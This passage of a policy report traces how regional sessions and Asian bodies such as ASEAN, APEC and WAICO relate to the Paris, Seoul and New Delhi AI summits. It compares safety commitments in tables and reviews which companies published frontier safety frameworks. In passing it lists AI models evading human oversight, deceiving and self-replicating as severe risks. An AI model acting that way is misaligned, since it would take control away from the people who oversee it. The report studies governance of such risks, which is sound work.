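| 21 October 2024 | Global Action Forum in Washington |
| 25 January 2025 | India-France roundtable in Bengaluru |
| 30 January | Draft with essentially the final wording |
| 6 February | EU governments finish approving the text |
| 10 and 11 February | Summit, with the Australia-Malaysia event and second India-France roundtable |

The events in Paris therefore came too late to shape the statement. PYMNTS cites a British government source who said that Britain had been unable to amend language it disliked. If Britain, which hosted the first summit, could not change the wording, a panel at an embassy had very little chance of doing so.

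One sentence varied between versions of the summit statement. The Council of the European Union's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, includes a claim to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which seems to refer to the governance group's map. In both the earlier leaked draft and the final text, governments instead take note of discussions in international forums. EU officials may have circulated an older version, or the hosts may have added the sentence and then removed it. The signed statement does not mention the map, which the group co-chaired by India had worked on for seven months.

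The Bengaluru roundtable is harder to rule out. It met five days before the draft, and some of the wording in its concept note is so close to the statement's that coincidence is unlikely. The note refers to AI's "implications for the workplace, training, and education", and the statement has "AI implications for workplaces, training and education". Both texts then discuss productivity and skill development.

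But the organisers wrote the concept note before anyone had met, so the discussion in Bengaluru did not produce the phrase. The organisers probably borrowed it from the summit's working papers. Alternatively, Indian officials may have put the same words into both documents, in which case the influence came from India's role in the preparations and would have been the same without the roundtable. If a draft of the statement from before 25 January contained the phrase, that would rule out the roundtable as its source.

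The statement included none of the roundtable's more specific aims, such as common terminology, shared lists of risks and a database of AI incidents. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, found that successive drafts had become less ambitious on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. Any effect the Bengaluru discussion had on the negotiators was not enough to reverse that trend.

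Hersey also noticed that the UN had become more prominent in the drafts and the OECD less so. India belongs to the UN but not the OECD, and Singh and Verdier intended their group's work to contribute to the UN's. The change plausibly reflects Indian influence, but China, Kenya or Brazil could also have asked for it.

The Washington forum took place early enough to influence the summit's text, and two French envoys heard its participants speak. Showing that it did would require an unusual proposal that appeared first in the forum's report and then in a later draft of the text. General support for equity or sustainability would not be evidence of influence, because nearly everyone involved already supported both. Comparing drafts also cannot reveal whether a conversation persuaded a negotiator to keep a phrase that would otherwise have been cut. The regional sessions were part of the summit,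 but the available evidence does not show that they changed its text.

### Follow-up in Bangkok, Shanghai and beyond

The statement named four later meetings at which governments would "follow up on our commitments". Two were in Asia: UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Thailand hosted in Bangkok in June 2025, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The governments set no task for either meeting and requested no report, and they had made few commitments that anyone could check. The most substantial of these commitments was the public-interest platform, but neither Thailand nor China was a founding member.

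China used the Shanghai conference mainly to launch its own action plan and propose WAICO. Both share aims with the Paris statement, such as narrowing the digital divide, but they grew out of China's 2023 initiative. The overlap is therefore not evidence that China was implementing the statement.

The Bangkok forum had a more natural connection to the Paris summit, since governments in Paris acknowledged UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. But a discussion of ethics in Bangkok would have fitted the Paris statement's priorities even if the delegates were not responding to it. Follow-up would have meant, for example, the platform's founders reporting which projects they had funded, or more Asian governments joining the observatories on energy and work. It is unclear whether either meeting did anything like this.

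Follow-up by the organisers of the smaller sessions is easier to trace. The India-France roundtables had become a regular channel between one summit host and the next, and the third, held in November 2025, was a preparatory event for the New Delhi summit. Bouverot co-chaired it, according to IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), and the agenda covered infrastructure, research and responsible governance.

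HTI later held more than 16 consultations about Southeast Asia and the Pacific. It planned to present a discussion paper in San Francisco in late April, alongside a large cybersecurity conference, and to finish a roadmap in July. The San Francisco presentation would be another meeting held outside a region that Dowling had described as too often left out. But the consultations let the region's officials and experts comment before the advice was final, an opportunity that the Paris statement's timetable had not given people at the embassy event.

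The roadmap was meant to guide the Australian foreign ministry's spending on AI training and other support in the region. If a regulator in Cambodia or Fiji told HTI that their country needed help testing chatbots, Australia might therefore provide a training course, even if no summit statement mentioned the request.

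## Which summit commitments reach regional texts

The regional sessions around the Paris summit had no visible effect on its statement. The summits' influence on regional texts is easier to check, because governments and companies made specific safety commitments at the first two summits, and Asian regional bodies have since written several texts on AI. All five of the main regional texts cover training and other capacity building, but none includes a request for developers to set a level of risk at which they would stop.

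### Five commitments and their sources

| Commitment | Summit source | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk thresholds | Seoul, 2024 | Developers publish a safety framework that defines the risks they will not accept |
| Testing before release | Bletchley, 2023 | Governments and developers test advanced models before the public can use them |
| Shared scientific assessment | Bletchley, renewed in Seoul | International experts review the evidence on what AI can do and how it could cause harm |
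| Capacity building | One clause at Bletchley, a full pillar in New Delhi | Countries with few AI specialists get training and other help |
| Interoperable rules | Seoul, 2024 | Governments make their AI frameworks compatible |

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU joined companies in taking up risk thresholds and aimed to develop shared ones, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Their examples of severe risk included a model that helps someone acquire a chemical weapon or that evades human oversight. China did not sign the ministers' non-binding text. Of ASEAN's ten members at the time, only Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed, so the other seven had not accepted the idea even in non-binding form.

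At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them still had not given Britain's institute early access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Heads of government backed interoperability in the Seoul Declaration, whose Asian signatories were Japan, South Korea and Singapore (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

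### What the regional texts contain

In the table below, "present" means a regional text supports roughly the same action as the summit commitment, even if only voluntarily. "Weakened" means the text covers the subject but leaves out an essential part.

| Commitment | Expanded ASEAN guide (January 2025) | ASEAN AI SAFE declaration (October 2025) | APEC AI Initiative (November 2025) | Chengdu Statement (July 2026) | WAICO agreement (July 2026) |
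|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk thresholds | Absent; frontier risks left for future consideration | Absent; general support for safeguards | Absent | Absent; paragraph 13 encourages industry to "enhance accountability" | Absent; general aim of "safe" development |
| Testing before release | Weakened: regional benchmarks and a list of preferred tools | Absent | Absent | Weakened: paragraph 15 supports open-source models with "strong security assurance" | Absent |
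| Shared scientific assessment | Weakened: contact between safety institutes | Weakened: members coordinate research | Absent | Absent; paragraph 12 covers exchange of information on scams and misuse | Absent; joint research is a form of capacity building |
| Capacity building | Present: skills for workers | Present: capacity building and shared knowledge | Present: retraining, public education and an AI centre | Present: paragraph 11, on training and technical assistance | Present: one of three work priorities |
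| Interoperable rules | Weakened: a common understanding of AI incidents | Present: alignment with regional principles and international standards | Weakened: exchange of policy advice | Weakened: paragraph 13, on sharing best practice in technical standards | Weakened: harmonised technical standards, but not laws |

The entries for ASEAN AI SAFE are based on summaries by CADE and the US-ASEAN Business Council, and those for WAICO are based on summaries by SESEC and the RCC. "Absent" is therefore a little less certain in those two columns, since a summary can omit a minor clause.

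The hardest entry to judge was testing in the Chengdu Statement. APEC ministers encourage support for open-source projects that use security assurance "through development and deployment", which would normally include some tests before release. But the passage covers only open-source work, and a model that is secure against hackers can still explain how to make a nerve agent, so a stricter reader could reasonably mark testing as absent.

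The similarities in the table do not establish that the summits influenced the regional texts. Three of the five texts were finished before the New Delhi summit, so they cannot have taken capacity building from its declaration. Asian governments were also running technology training programmes long before the Bletchley summit, and would probably have included training in these texts without the summits.

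The commitments that require the most from developers appeared least often in regional texts. Governments can train officials or compare standards without restricting any company, whereas a threshold could force a company to cancel a product.

### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists five from Asia and the Middle East: South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu AI, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), and the other two were Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit.

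The companies' promises have three parts, the longest of which covers risk management. Each company agrees to assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and check how close each model comes. It must describe the safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

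The second part covers accountability inside the company, which must assign people and money to this work. In the third, the company promises to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments and what part outsiders, including governments, play in checking them. It can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share more with its home government.

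The companies also promised to follow current good practice, such as red teaming, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of biology students with only an internet connection can complete an exercise that stands in for making a dangerous virus. A company sets a threshold of 25 per cent and will not release a model that raises the share above it. Its new model raises the share to 40 per cent, but a filter on dangerous questions lowers it to 10 per cent, so the company can offer the model through its own website. The commitment would still prevent it from publishing the weights for anyone to download, because users could remove the filter and the share would return to 40 per cent. The commitment is therefore especially demanding for developers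 of open models, including several of China's leading companies.

The commitments have no penalties, and each company chooses its own thresholds. They also apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model is six months behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to report.

### What the Asian signatories published

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Seven of the 20 are Asian, counting the two from the United Arab Emirates. Most of the table below is based on the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models.

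| Company | Home | Safety framework on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Published a framework on a different subject |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax and 01.AI (joined later) | China | None by December 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None by December 2025 |

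Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers "on-device" AI, which runs on a phone or household appliance rather than in a data centre. Samsung tests models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, has a red team attack them, and plans a second test after its developers address the problems. This is sensible for a company that sells televisions and phones, but the framework lacks the main things Samsung had promised, which were a severe-risk threshold and a procedure for abandoning a model.

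In *AI Ethics*, last updated in June 2026, Samsung counts the framework as fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". This may be a different promise from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, since Samsung, Naver, Kakao, LG and others signed the pledge as a separate text a day later. The pledge covered cooperation with safety institutes and ways to identify AI-generated content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*.

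Zhipu has published less, although it is probably the most important of the seven for frontier safety. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to CAISI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Zhipu about its plans to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Zhipu replied that it had internal plans but preferred not to release them because its models had not reached AGI. That explanation does not fit the Seoul commitments, which apply to the most advanced models of the day whether or not they count as AGI.

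A year later Zhipu still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts gave the company a D- overall, the fifth-best result of nine. They found that it was more open than its Chinese peers and had some useful incident-response arrangements, but criticised it for leaving extreme risks to government guidance. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul, had no framework either.

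Companies outside Asia also fell short. After the February 2025 deadline, a civil society tracker cited by ITU found that six of the original sixteen companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them partly and six had not met them. France's Mistral came last in the 2026 index. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among the leaders, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

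A published framework may also commit a company to very little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They note that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. A vague framework could therefore become a legal problem as well as a broken promise.

Some of the most relevant Chinese work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not on the Seoul list. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's analysis of frontier risks in February 2026. The laboratory has proposed "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised, but the laboratory's proposals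 do not bind Zhipu or Alibaba. South Korea has gone further by writing safety duties for advanced models into its AI Basic Act. In both cases, ideas about severe risk have reached Asia through national institutions rather than regional texts.

### The scientific report and the UN panel

At Bletchley, governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science of AI risk, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Ministers in Seoul backed further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit.

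The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as a review of what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and practical ways to reduce them. These methods include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. The report's experts also acknowledge that benchmarks are immature and much of the evidence is missing.

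A review like this would be useful to an ASEAN working group with few specialists. The expanded guide reported a broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control. With a yearly review, officials would know when to revisit that judgement. ASEAN would not need to write its own report. It could ask a few experts to add a chapter on Southeast Asia, covering issues such as weak AI safeguards in Khmer and scams aimed at migrant workers, and have its ministers discuss it.

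The UN has since created a second source of shared science on AI. Its members agreed in 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel, and in August 2025 the General Assembly gave the panel 40 seats and the job of reporting each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's experts serve as individuals, so ASEAN and APEC have no seats. The UN route may still suit Southeast Asia better than the summits do, because Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam all belong to the UN but endorsed neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration.

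Asian regional groups seem to have played little part when the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Eleven days later, Kao told an audience in Shanghai that the Dialogue's success would depend on what governments did before they met again, but he did not mention an ASEAN position or proposal. He described a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is stronger than anything in ASEAN's own texts, but it is one sentence in a speech and not a binding commitment. Of the Asian groups, WAICO has the most formal link to this process, because supporting the UN's role is one of its three priorities.

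### The New Delhi summit

Preparations for the New Delhi summit were mostly about access to AI. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact the Role of International Cooperation* (2025) records a session in June 2025, eight months before the summit, at which speakers named infrastructure, skills and data in local languages as barriers for poorer countries. A UN official described an "optimism divide" in which 70 per cent of people in developing countries expected AI to help development, while people in richer countries worried more about jobs and other risks. India and Japan were the only Asian governments on the panel.

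There is stronger evidence that this session influenced a summit than there is for any of the meetings before Paris. Abhishek Agarwal of India's AI mission proposed a global collection of AI applications in fields such as health and farming, which other countries could adapt. In the New Delhi declaration, governments took note of a "Global AI Impact Commons" for spreading successful uses of AI across regions. The proposal was specific and came before the declaration, so it plausibly influenced the text. But Agarwal worked for the host government, which could have added the idea without the session, and the example shows India's influence rather than that of an Asian group.

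Estimates of the summit's attendance range from 300,000, from Brookings, to about 600,000 in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. An earlier copy posted by the embassy in Belgrade has slightly fewer endorsers but the same five ASEAN members. Myanmar and the Philippines are new since Paris, while Thailand, which signed there, is missing. Fourteen of APEC's 21 members endorsed the declaration, including China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In South Asia, India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka endorsed it, but Pakistan did not. Neither ASEAN nor APEC endorsed it as an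 organisation.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Commended | Not mentioned |
| Companies' safety commitments | Noted | Not mentioned; "industry-led voluntary measures" recognised |
| Competition | A priority | Not mentioned |
| Access to AI | A priority, with a new platform | A priority, with several voluntary platforms |
| Environment | Sustainability | Energy efficiency |
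| Work | Good jobs and a network of observatories | Training and reskilling |
| United States and Britain | Did not sign | Endorsed |

Singh and colleagues point out that the word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. One of the summit's working groups was on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In that section, the governments recognise a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, but they do not say what developers should test for, or when.

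These changes probably helped win over the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that it may still accept voluntary cooperation, and the declaration is entirely voluntary. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because its complaint in Paris was about national security and the New Delhi text has little more on that subject.

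Thirteen companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages and cultures. The signatories included four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket) as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The promise on languages addresses a weakness found in joint tests by safety institutes, where safeguards often worked less well outside English. Unlike the companies that made commitments in Seoul, the New Delhi signatories did not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

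The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, could revisit some of this. ASEAN and APEC do not appear to have announced any contribution yet. ASEAN's digital ministers meet in Brunei in January, which would leave five months to send the Swiss hosts a proposal, much better timing than an embassy event during the summit.

### Why the thresholds are missing

Southeast Asia has few companies that build frontier models, which partly explains ASEAN's silence on thresholds. Laos, for example, has no such developers to ask for safety frameworks. But this cannot explain the same silence from APEC, whose members include the United States and China, or from WAICO, which China founded. South Korea also legislated despite lacking such models at home.

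Development priorities explain why all five texts include capacity building, but they explain less well what was left out. A sentence supporting thresholds would require almost nothing of Cambodia, because companies in California and Beijing would do the work. Some governments may fear that stricter safety rules would make advanced models more expensive or delay their arrival. That would be a reason to oppose thresholds, but nothing in the texts suggests that anyone debated them.

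As an explanation, rivalry between the United States and China fits APEC best, because either country can block a text there. *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (Digital Watch, 2025) records a panel at which the American official Jennifer Bachus warned against over-regulation and against authoritarian governments stealing AI technology. The Chinese vice minister, Shan Zhongde, wanted AI that people can trace and monitor, and more work on international standards. Starting from those positions, the two countries would find it difficult to agree on which models are too dangerous to release. Rivalry fits ASEAN's texts less well, because neither country had a vote on them. It also did not prevent a broad agreement in New Delhi, where China endorsed the declaration in the same week that India joined the American-led Pax Silica.

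The summits also moved away from safety. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit, told the same panel that "we didn't really want to focus on regulation". If regional officials follow the summits, their later texts should contain less about frontier risk, and ASEAN's do. The expanded guide, published three weeks before Paris, covers biological weapons and loss of control, while the risks listed for ASEAN AI SAFE nine months later are closer to everyday crime and misinformation. The summits' shift can explain this change, but it can't explain why ASEAN's texts never included thresholds, because ASEAN's drafters had already left them out of the guide eight months after Seoul, when safety was still the summits' main subject.

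No single explanation covers all five texts. The most likely explanation for ASEAN's is that few members had developers to regulate and most had never signed up to thresholds. The need for American and Chinese consent is probably enough to explain APEC's. WAICO's is the hardest to explain, because China's own 2023 initiative called for governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already drafted red lines that a working group could use. China may have judged that developing countries would rather join an organisation that offered training.
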